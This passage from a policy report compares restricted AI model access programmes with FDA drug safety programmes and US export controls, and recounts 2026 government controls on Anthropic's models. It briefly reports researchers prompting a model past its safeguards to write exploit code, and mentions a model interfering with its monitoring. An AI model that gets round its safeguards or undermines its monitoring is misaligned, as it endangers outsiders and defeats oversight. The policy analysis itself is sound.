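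A volume minimum is a worse idea for AI than for heart procedures. A heart team gets safer with practice, and treating 200 patients doesn't create a security risk. With a restricted model, more use may improve the supervisors' judgement, but more users also increase the chance of a leak. A minimum would push organizations to use the model more than they need in order to keep their access. A developer that wants practised supervisors can have them rehearse on test systems instead.

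### Where surgery is a poor guide

Bildsten saw the torn rectum while Taylor was still on the operating table. With AI, the harm may fall on a stranger months later, and nobody may connect it with the organization that used the model. If an engineer at the power company leaks an exploit, the victim could be a bank abroad. A deleted database is more like a surgical complication because people notice it at once, so a registry of accidents in live systems might work. Deployers would have to report how many tasks their agents ran and how many went wrong, just as hospitals enter every TAVR patient in a registry.

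Even visible outcomes are hard to interpret without context. At the *Taylor* trial, the family's lawyers offered a list of 233 robotic operations at Harrison, with notes on complications, to challenge a witness who had called the programme a success. The judge excluded it, partly because no expert was there to explain which complications were serious or which operations were comparable to Taylor's. A developer with a list of AI agent errors would also need to know which errors were serious and which came from comparable deployments.

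A surgeon also controls the robot throughout the operation, so a hospital that assesses her can learn a good deal about how her next operation will go. A deployer may have 75 users and many agents working overnight, with no one person's skill determining the result. Medicare's rule is a closer comparison because it covers the team, the intensive care unit and the hospital's experience together, but a few identifiable people still perform each procedure.

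The da Vinci changes slowly, so 200 operations with it are useful preparation for the next one. An organization that got Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have been using Mythos 5 by August and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its staff would have kept their general habits, such as reading a change before approving it, but some of what they knew about the model's particular mistakes would have been out of date. A deployer therefore benefits more from routines that work with an unfamiliar model than from long experience with an old one.

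## What do the FDA's restricted drug programmes show?

Medicare's rule for heart valves controls only payment, but the FDA controls the supply of some drugs. It lets the manufacturer of such a drug sell it only to hospitals, clinics and pharmacies enrolled in that drug's safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Enrolled sites are called certified settings.

The FDA reserves these restrictions for drugs it would otherwise keep off the market. A drug may be too dangerous for general release but still do more good than harm in a hospital that is ready for its side effects, so the FDA approves it for use only in such hospitals. OpenAI took a similar approach when it dropped some of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's filters and relied on its customers' governance. The drug programmes have existed since 2008, long enough to show how this approach can fail.

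### What the law allows

Congress passed the law *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* in 2007, and it is now section 355-1 of title 21 of the U.S. Code. Under it, the FDA may require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when it decides that one is necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The agency has to consider how many people will probably take the drug, how ill they are, how much the drug should help them and how long they will take it. It also considers how serious the side effects are and whether the active ingredient is new. The FDA can require a REMS for a drug already on the market if new safety information emerges.

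The mildest programmes involve little more than a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The law calls the stronger measures "elements to assure safe use", and sets a stricter test for them. The drug must be effective, and its risk must be so serious that the FDA would refuse or withdraw approval without these measures. The FDA can then require one or more of the following:

- special training or certification for the people who prescribe the drug;
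- certification of the pharmacies, practitioners or hospitals that dispense it;
- dispensing only in certain places, such as hospitals;
- evidence that a patient can take the drug safely, such as a laboratory result, before the patient receives it;
- monitoring of each patient;
- enrolment of each patient in a registry.

In May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), and 59 of those programmes included elements to assure safe use, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*. Of these elements, hospital certification is the closest to gating AI access on the deployer's operational maturity.

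The law also protects people who might lose access. Each element must match a specific risk on the drug's label, and the FDA must publish within 30 days an explanation of how the element will reduce that risk. The elements must not unduly burden patients, particularly those who are seriously ill or live in rural areas. Any willing provider in a frontier (very sparsely populated) area must have the opportunity to become certified.

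The manufacturer designs the programme, runs it and assesses whether it works, while the FDA approves the design and reviews the assessments. If the manufacturer breaks the rules, the FDA can fine it up to $250,000 per violation, or up to $10 million if the violations continue, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013). The manufacturer may have to audit the hospitals that use its drug. A hospital that neglects its duties mainly risks losing access to the drug.

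### A hospital prepares for CAR-T therapy

CAR-T cell therapy treats some blood cancers, and the FDA first approved it in 2017. Doctors collect a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and the manufacturer alters them to attack cells that carry a particular marker. A few weeks later, the hospital infuses them back into the patient. If the altered cells multiply quickly, they can set off cytokine release syndrome, a flood of immune signals that causes fever and low blood pressure and sometimes kills. The therapy can also cause confusion and seizures.

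A drug called tocilizumab blocks one of the signals and usually brings the syndrome under control, but the hospital needs to have it ready. Under the REMS, a hospital that wanted to treat its first lymphoma patient went through these steps:

1. It appointed a representative, who took the manufacturer's training and enrolled the hospital.
2. The representative trained the staff who would prescribe, dispense or infuse the cells to recognize and treat the two kinds of reaction.
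3. Before the infusion, the pharmacy confirmed that it had at least two doses of tocilizumab for this patient, available within two hours.
4. The patient stayed near the treatment centre for four weeks, as Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*, describes.
5. If the patient had a serious reaction, the hospital reported it to the manufacturer.

The tocilizumab rule is a good example of a checkable control. It addresses one known danger with one known remedy. An auditor can count the doses, but would find it harder to tell whether a night nurse will recognize the syndrome.

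The FDA (2025) ended the programme for the six approved therapies in June 2025. It reasoned that specialists now had established guidelines and long experience of managing the reactions, that reports of the reactions had remained stable, and that labels and patient guides could convey the risks. It also wanted to reduce the burden on hospitals and improve access, particularly for rural patients. Under the new labels, patients should stay near a healthcare facility for two weeks instead of four.

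Stable reports are weak evidence by themselves, because hospitals submitted them while the restrictions were in force. Hospitals' experience is a stronger argument, since by 2025 a competent hospital would keep tocilizumab in stock whether or not anyone required it. In June 2023 the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy gathered more than 70 clinicians, regulators, accreditors and manufacturers to consider whether hospitals' existing procedures already served the programme's purpose, according to ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025). The FDA still requires manufacturers to report adverse events and run safety studies that follow patients for 15 years.

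### The fentanyl programme

The programme for fast-acting fentanyl had far more certified users than the one for CAR-T and much worse results. The drug comes in lozenges, tablets and sprays that relieve sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. A patient whose body isn't used to opioids can stop breathing at any dose. From March 2012, prescribers, pharmacists and patients had to certify that they understood this risk.

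For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined 4,877 pages of documents obtained from the FDA. In the manufacturers' surveys, 87% of prescribers knew after one year that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, and 92% knew after five years. Both figures were above the 65% that the FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat as adequate.

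The first analysis of insurance claims, nearly four years into the programme, found that 12,916 of the 25,322 patients prescribed the drug (51%) had no recent record of the regular opioid use that would make it safe for them. A year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. Claims can misclassify patients, such as those who paid cash for their other opioids, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to check the method. Even if half of the 51% were misclassified, about one in four patients would still have been unsuitable.

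Each survey also closed at about 300 responses, when only about 6% of the prescribers contacted had answered. The more serious problem was that the surveys measured knowledge, and a doctor can know a rule and still break it. In the fourth year, 34% of the prescribers surveyed reported prescribing the drugs for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, which was outside the approved use.

A group of the manufacturers ran the programme and looked for violations. The group could suspend or remove prescribers, but over five years it reported no prescriptions to unsuitable patients and no removals. Removing a prescriber would have cost the manufacturers sales. The manufacturers and some doctors had also complained that the rules interfered with clinical judgement, and the FDA responded by changing what prescribers had to sign. The original statement was "My patient is opioid tolerant". In the new one,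 prescribers confirmed that they understood which patients count as tolerant. A prescriber who gave the drug to a patient who was not opioid tolerant would have made a false statement only under the original wording.

AI developers that rely on attestation can make the same mistake. The statement "We replace our keys every seven days" is either true or false of a particular company, but "We understand that keys should be replaced regularly" could be true even of a company that, like the medical software firm, hasn't replaced one in years.

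The FDA concluded in December 2017 that the programme was failing to meet its overall goal and most of its objectives. Prescribing had fallen in the first year and then risen almost to its earlier level, according to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019). In December 2020, five years after the first claims analysis, the FDA approved a stricter version that required prescribers to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to check for changes each time they dispensed the drug. The FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024) reports that the manufacturers later decided to stop production, by which time fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. With so few patients left, it would be hard to say how well the new checks worked.

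### Evidence from the other programmes

Fentanyl was an unusually bad case, but the FDA often couldn't tell whether its other programmes worked either. For its 2013 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General examined manufacturers' assessments of 49 programmes. Nearly half of the assessments lacked information the FDA had requested, and ten were late. The FDA missed its own 60-day review target for all but one of them.

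The FDA found that only seven of the 49 programmes met all their goals. The other 42 may have done some good, because a programme could miss one goal and still prevent injuries. The FDA had no reliable method for measuring effectiveness, and it could ask manufacturers for particular data but could not compel them to provide it. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek this power and review assessments on time. It closed both recommendations as implemented 12 years later, in March 2025.

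The later paper *Patient and Caregiver Experiences* notes that little is still known about whether the stricter programmes make drug use safer or improve patients' health. These effects are hard to measure partly because a REMS usually covers every user of a drug from the same day, which leaves no comparison group. An AI developer could avoid this problem by introducing a new requirement for half its customers three months before the rest and comparing the two groups.

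### Clozapine and missing blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that doesn't respond to other treatments. It can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients in Finland died in the 1970s, soon after the drug was introduced there. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required the manufacturer to supply the drug only to patients who had regular blood tests. In 2015, a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) covering all manufacturers replaced the earlier system.

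Patients on clozapine needed a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. The prescriber entered each result in a database, which the pharmacy checked before dispensing. According to *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, the pharmacy withheld the drug if the result was missing. A recorded test result was much stronger evidence than a signature. But a patient with healthy blood could still go without treatment because a clinic was late entering data, and people who stop clozapine after doing well on it risk relapse and a return to hospital.

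The system could also fail. In November 2021 the programme moved to a new vendor, and every prescriber and pharmacy had to recertify. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes long waits on the phone and frustrated doctors and patients. For many patients, the programme had become a bigger immediate danger than the risk it was there to control, and that same month the FDA announced that it would not object if pharmacists dispensed clozapine without the programme's authorization.

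About two-thirds of the 196 doctors who answered the survey by Sarpatwari and colleagues thought that the benefits of the testing requirement outweighed its drawbacks, although 60% agreed that it often delayed treatment. The survey covered only doctors who had recently prescribed clozapine, so it missed any who had avoided the drug because of the paperwork. A developer that surveyed only its approved customers would likewise miss discouraged applicants.

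In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the clozapine programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). The FDA (2025) removed it the following June after reviewing 20 years of data. It had concluded that doctors now understood the risk well enough for the label to be sufficient, and patients and carers had told it that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The risk remains, and the FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without a test result.

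Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of about 200,000 patients. After the FDA's announcement, the average monthly rate of new prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients. The rate rose even though new prescriptions fell from 154 a month to 140, because the number of patients in the comparison fell faster. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in whose records the database held. The share of patients on clozapine rose from 6% to 7%, far below the 20–30% who might benefit, so the programme was probably only one of several obstacles to its use.

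### Generic competitors and the CREATES Act

Manufacturers could also use a REMS to keep out competitors. To win approval for a generic drug, a company needs a few thousand doses of the original for tests showing that its version matches. Normally it buys them from a wholesaler. Under a restrictive REMS, the wholesaler can sell only to certified customers, so the generic company has to ask the original manufacturer. Some manufacturers refused, arguing that a sale to an uncertified company would break the safety rules.

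In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, accusing it of using such restrictions to withhold samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. The refusal was hard to challenge because thalidomide does cause severe birth defects. The companies settled in 2019.

A manufacturer could also delay a competitor by being slow to share its safety system. Before 2019, a generic drug generally had to share a single safety system with the original drug unless the FDA granted a waiver. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* reports that 37 states sued Reckitt, the manufacturer of the addiction treatment Suboxone, in 2016, alleging that it had failed to take part in a legally required shared programme.

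The 2007 law already prohibited manufacturers from using the safety elements to block or delay generic drugs, but it gave generic companies no quick way to get samples. The CREATES Act of December 2019 provided one. If the drug has a restrictive REMS, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorization to handle it safely. The manufacturer then has 31 days to sell it enough of the drug on commercially reasonable terms. If the manufacturer doesn't, the generic company can sue, and the court can order the sale and award legal costs. If the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court can also award up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay.

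That last remedy is important because delay is profitable. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year earns $10 million in under four days, so a fine of that size, the maximum for continuing REMS violations, would hardly matter to its manufacturer. Under the CREATES Act, the same manufacturer could owe about $500 million for withholding samples for six months. Congress also specified that supplying samples to an eligible company does not violate a REMS, and it allowed generic companies to use their own safety systems if these are equally safe.

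The manufacturers' financial interest explains both the fentanyl and the generic cases. Fentanyl manufacturers had little reason to exclude careless prescribers, whose prescriptions brought in sales. Other manufacturers had a strong incentive to exclude competitors, even careful ones, who would take their sales. A seller that controls access may therefore screen its customers too loosely. It may also keep out competitors unnecessarily, and can cite safety as the reason. AI developers face similar conflicts of interest when they choose who gets their models.

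### How AI access programmes compare

AI developers have more freedom than drug manufacturers to set and change the rules:

| | Drug under a REMS | Restricted AI model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA approves them | The developer |
| Who checks customers | The manufacturer, through enrolment records and sometimes audits | The developer, through attestations, documents and its platform |
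| Who checks the gatekeeper | The FDA, mainly from the manufacturer's own assessments | The published terms include no regular outside review |
| When the conditions come up for review | After 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, at a minimum | When the developer chooses |
| Who lifts a restriction | The FDA | The developer |

Brennan (2019), in *Study Evaluates How an Opioid's REMS Did Not Work as Intended*, reported that an editorial published with the fentanyl study recommended that the FDA design these programmes itself and that a neutral third party run them. A similar arrangement would suit AI. The developer should help write the conditions because it knows most about what its model can do. But it doesn't need to decide whether a particular competitor or critic meets them, and an outside administrator with no sales at stake would find it easier to revoke a large customer's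 access.

AI developers have one advantage over the fentanyl manufacturers, which depended on insurance claims to learn how doctors used the drug. A developer that retains a customer's records can check from the first week whether the customer is doing what it said it would. Customers exempt from data retention would need some other check, such as an independent reviewer who reads a sample of the customers' own logs.

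The FDA could lift the CAR-T restrictions after eight years partly because the reactions had stayed much the same, so hospitals could learn to manage them. AI models change much faster, which is a reason to judge each control separately. After two years of evidence that customers handle logins well, logins might need less checking, even if agents need more because a new model tends to interfere with its monitoring.

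Clozapine shows the opposite danger, that a restriction can outlive its usefulness. Blood tests remained a condition of supply for 36 years. When a developer first restricts a model, it could reduce this risk by publishing the date of the next review and the evidence that would lead it to relax the rules. It should still be more cautious than the FDA, because much of the risk from a flaw-finding model may fall on outsiders who have no choice about it. A patient who takes clozapine bears most of the risk but also receives the benefit, and can decide with a doctor whether to take it.

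### FDA-style approval for AI models

Some researchers want a regulator to approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme based mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, and partly on the FDA. It would apply to any model whose planned training would use more computing power than a high threshold.

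The developer would first need permission to train the model, and that permission would depend on agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions for deployment and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

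The experiments test the model, so without the card this would be capability gating by a public body. The conditions on the card could serve the same purpose as a REMS. For the flaw-finding model, a card might allow access only to organizations that give staff personal logins, run the model on copies of their systems, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The hospital network would qualify, and the software firm would know exactly what to change to qualify.

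*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe to deploy, or reliable experiments to test them all. It also acknowledges that a developer might use a model internally without permission. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows that internal use can harm outsiders. The paper adds that the computing threshold might capture models that pose little danger, and that the process could slow useful work.

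Speed may be the hardest problem. The FDA normally has 180 days to act on a proposed REMS. If a regulator had been given the same time from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it could have taken until 4 October to settle the conditions. By then, customers had had access to Mythos 5 for at least a month. The FDA's fentanyl programme applied one set of rules to a whole class of products. An AI regulator could likewise write conditions for a class of ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and apply them to each new model with that ability. Organizations that already met the conditions could move to the new model without waiting another six months.

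## How do governments check the end users of chips and models?

The US government has screened the customers of American technology companies for decades through export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad and who may receive them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items, including advanced AI chips. A foreign company that wants controlled chips mainly has to satisfy BIS that it is what it claims to be and will use them as promised, whereas a hospital that wants a restricted drug has to show that it can deal with the side effects. BIS looks more closely at how a buyer runs its operations under one scheme, Validated End-User status.

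In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied its export powers to AI models as well, and for 18 days it controlled who could use Anthropic's two strongest ones.

### Licences, end-use statements and visits

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell 200 AI servers to a cloud company in the United Arab Emirates, and the chips inside need a licence. The end-user check goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer compares the buyer's name with government lists of restricted organizations and looks for anything suspicious about the order.
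2. It applies to BIS for a licence, naming the buyer, any middlemen, the end user and the intended use. The end user may have to sign an end-use statement, promising not to resell the servers or use them for a forbidden purpose.
3. Officials from several departments, including Defense and State, review the application. If they have doubts about the buyer, an officer can visit it before BIS decides, which is called a pre-licence check.
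4. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions.
5. After delivery, an officer may visit again to see whether the servers are where they should be. This is a post-shipment verification.

BIS publishes examples of suspicious signs, which it calls red flags. A buyer may be unwilling to explain what the product is for, or may turn down the installation and training that normally come with it. The order may not suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders advanced computers. An exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, and can't avoid this duty by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

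BIS carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, a record at the time. It receives roughly 40,000 licence applications a year, so officers would have visited the buyer for fewer than 4% of them even if every check had concerned a different application. If officers chose at random, a company that received ten licensed shipments would have about a one in three chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.9625^10 ≈ 32%). They instead choose the cases that worry them, which makes the visits more useful but means that the failure rate among visited buyers would overstate the rate among all buyers.

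A willing buyer can fail a check because its government won't arrange the visit. American officers, for example, need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a company in China. BIS keeps an Unverified List of organizations that it could not confirm as genuine, and exporters face extra requirements when they sell to them. It added 33 Chinese organizations in February 2022, and removed 27 Chinese organizations in August 2023 after verifying them. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS puts a company on the list if its government has prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much tighter restrictions.

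The paperwork is easy to falsify. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them with an invented brand name and falsifying the shipping documents. Inspectors who visit a site are harder to deceive, but they see the servers on only one day and may learn little about how they are used the rest of the year. An AI developer that hosts its own model, by contrast, can see every request but not who is sending it.

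### Validated End-User status

In 2007 BIS created Validated End-User status under section 748.15 of its regulations, first for China and then for India, because reviewing every shipment separately makes little sense for a factory that buys the same controlled parts each month. Once the government has validated an end user, exporters can send it an agreed list of items without applying for a licence each time. This is close to deployer gating, because the government assesses the organization once and then relies on its routines.

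The published criteria combine how an applicant operates with where its loyalties lie. A committee from several departments considers:

- whether the applicant has worked exclusively on civil uses;
- whether it has complied with US export controls;
- whether it is able to meet the programme's conditions, which include keeping records of what it receives;
- whether it agrees to on-site reviews by US officials;
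- what relationships it has with US and foreign companies.

The committee can require an on-site review before approving an applicant, and officials can return afterwards. It may also consider how well the applicant's country enforces export controls, which the applicant cannot influence.

The chipmaker SMIC was one of the first five companies approved in China, in October 2007. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, citing evidence of its activities with companies in China's military industry. SMIC denied any military ties. It may well have kept excellent records throughout. An inspector who counts machines and reads logs learns whether an organization can account for what it has, but learns much less about whom it might help in ten years.

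In autumn 2024 BIS added a version for data centres, open to operators outside China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. It resembles the AI access programmes more than the original did, because a data centre rents computing power to others and so also controls who gets access. An applicant has to describe its current and expected customers, its computing equipment and network, its physical and remote access controls, its supply chain protections, and its staff training in export rules. It must accept on-site reviews and report to the US government, which can ask the host country for security assurances.

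These conditions would quickly expose the shared key at the medical software firm. An operator has to explain who can log in and then show an inspector, so a document that anyone may copy would not be enough. The controls for Anthropic's Red Team Access overlap partly with these conditions, but Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for most of its controls.

A company can meet the conditions for validated end-user status for years and still lose it when policy changes, however good its controls are. At the end of August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China, and it soon announced the same for TSMC's plant in Nanjing. All of them lost it on 31 December. The department called the arrangement a loophole that put American competitors at a disadvantage. It did not accuse the plants of keeping poor records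 or of passing equipment to anyone the government had not approved. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not to expand or upgrade, and it then issued licences covering 2026.

### Chips that a customer rents from abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. BIS advised in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 Congress was still considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over such access.

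BIS restricted the chips instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

To comply, an operator may need to know more about those customers than it is used to. Suppose a Chinese company rents a tenth of a data centre through each of four subsidiaries in Singapore, Dubai, London and Jakarta. No single account looks large, and none has a Chinese address. The operator will discover that one company is using 40% of its capacity only if someone traces who owns each account and adds up the use. So even a rule about nationality depends on the routines of the organization applying it.

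### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order creates a category, "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

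The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order states that none of this authorizes compulsory licensing.

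The order requires officials who receive a model to follow appropriate rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality, but it sets no corresponding rules for trusted partners. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Organizations like these often have few security staff, so a strict test of operational maturity would exclude many of the defenders the order is meant to help.

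### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

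On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. News Times (2026) reported that Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

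In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later tested other models on the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. The report did show that a user could get past one of the safeguards.

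Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security, a legal website, explains that BIS does not publish these "is informed" letters and that they normally concern dealings with specific organizations. It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

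An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that the department restricted access for foreign nationals from every country when the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit never settled whether the department had the power it used.

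### The permission of 26 June and the end of the controls

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that his letter listed the institutions in an annex and lifted the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so an American at an unlisted bank could not use the model.

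OpenAI went through a similar process without a formal order when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer.

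The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In his letter, Lutnick attributed the decision to three commitments by Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

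Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless programming requests more often. All these remedies concerned the model or its developer, and none of the published ones required a customer to change how it ran its systems. The dispute was over a weakness in the safeguards and ended mostly with Anthropic strengthening them, which is closer to capability gating than to deployer gating.

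### The trusted partners after June

In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the organizations on their Glasswing and Daybreak lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said companies took part voluntarily. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company that has just lost its best product for more than two weeks may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

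Officials finished the framework in August and discussed it with selected companies, but didn't publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. During the 30-day government review, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. It remained unclear which trusted partners would get early access.

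The government has applied operational controls to its own reviewers. It may apply them to trusted partners too, but outsiders can't tell. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

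### Was operational maturity one of the criteria?

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that when the June permission came through, the administration had not revealed how it would vet organizations or what criteria it would use to choose them. The events offer some clues.

Nationality clearly mattered, because every organization in Anthropic's account of the June list was American. Their work also mattered, since Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Links to a rival state mattered too, as Semafor reports that US officials were concerned about Mythos partners too closely tied to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

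The best evidence for a process test is in the letter of 26 June, though Lutnick seems to have had the developer's safeguards in mind. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The risk of diversion depends partly on how an organization manages its logins and staff, so a careful official would have looked at both. But Lutnick referred to risks in the models and to progress in talks with Anthropic.

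The organizations that joined Glasswing in June came from many countries, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. After 26 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including the international ones. If the foreign partners had met the same requirements as the American ones, operational maturity can't explain why they had to wait. Many of the approved organizations may well have been well run, but if so, Anthropic had already checked this and the government was adding a different test.

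The government may ask about operations privately. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns companies that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. That description would fit a questionnaire about access controls or one about foreign investors. The government now helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, and Anthropic publishes a list of controls for that tier.

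### Unseen criteria and no recourse

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting users and giving them different levels of access, but objects on grounds of accountability. Somebody has to set those levels, and outsiders should be able to see the criteria and have some recourse if they are denied access. Under the executive order, officials use a classified threshold to decide which models the government sees first, and no outsider can check how they apply it.

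RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model. Published articles of the AI Act set out the office's powers to request information and carry out evaluations. The comparison is fair, but those powers are for testing models, not for choosing their customers. Validated End-User status is a closer precedent for that. BIS publishes the criteria, the names of approved companies and the items they may receive, and it did so even for factories in China.

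The order also offers little recourse, since it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A bank missing from the June list had no application to defend and was given no reason it could respond to. By contrast, BIS must tell applicants for ordinary export licences if it intends to refuse them, and then allow 20 days for a response. Anthropic's own programme also lets refused applicants try again.

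Fatimah reports that Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." RUSI adds that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. A company negotiating alone has little leverage if officials want a particular customer removed.

The administration based its case on national security, citing the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would misuse the models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to those of nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan. An official who believes this can't wait for months of public consultation while a model with a reported flaw in its safeguards is available to anyone. The government also has intelligence about front companies that a developer lacks, and publishing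 it could reveal the source.

Some of the secrecy is justified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that a detailed test of attack skills could guide attackers. A hostile intelligence service that knew how officials look for foreign influence might design a front company to pass the check. But neither argument explains why the government would need to hide operational requirements such as personal logins and short-lived keys. Anthropic publishes its own requirements, and an attacker gains very little by reading them.

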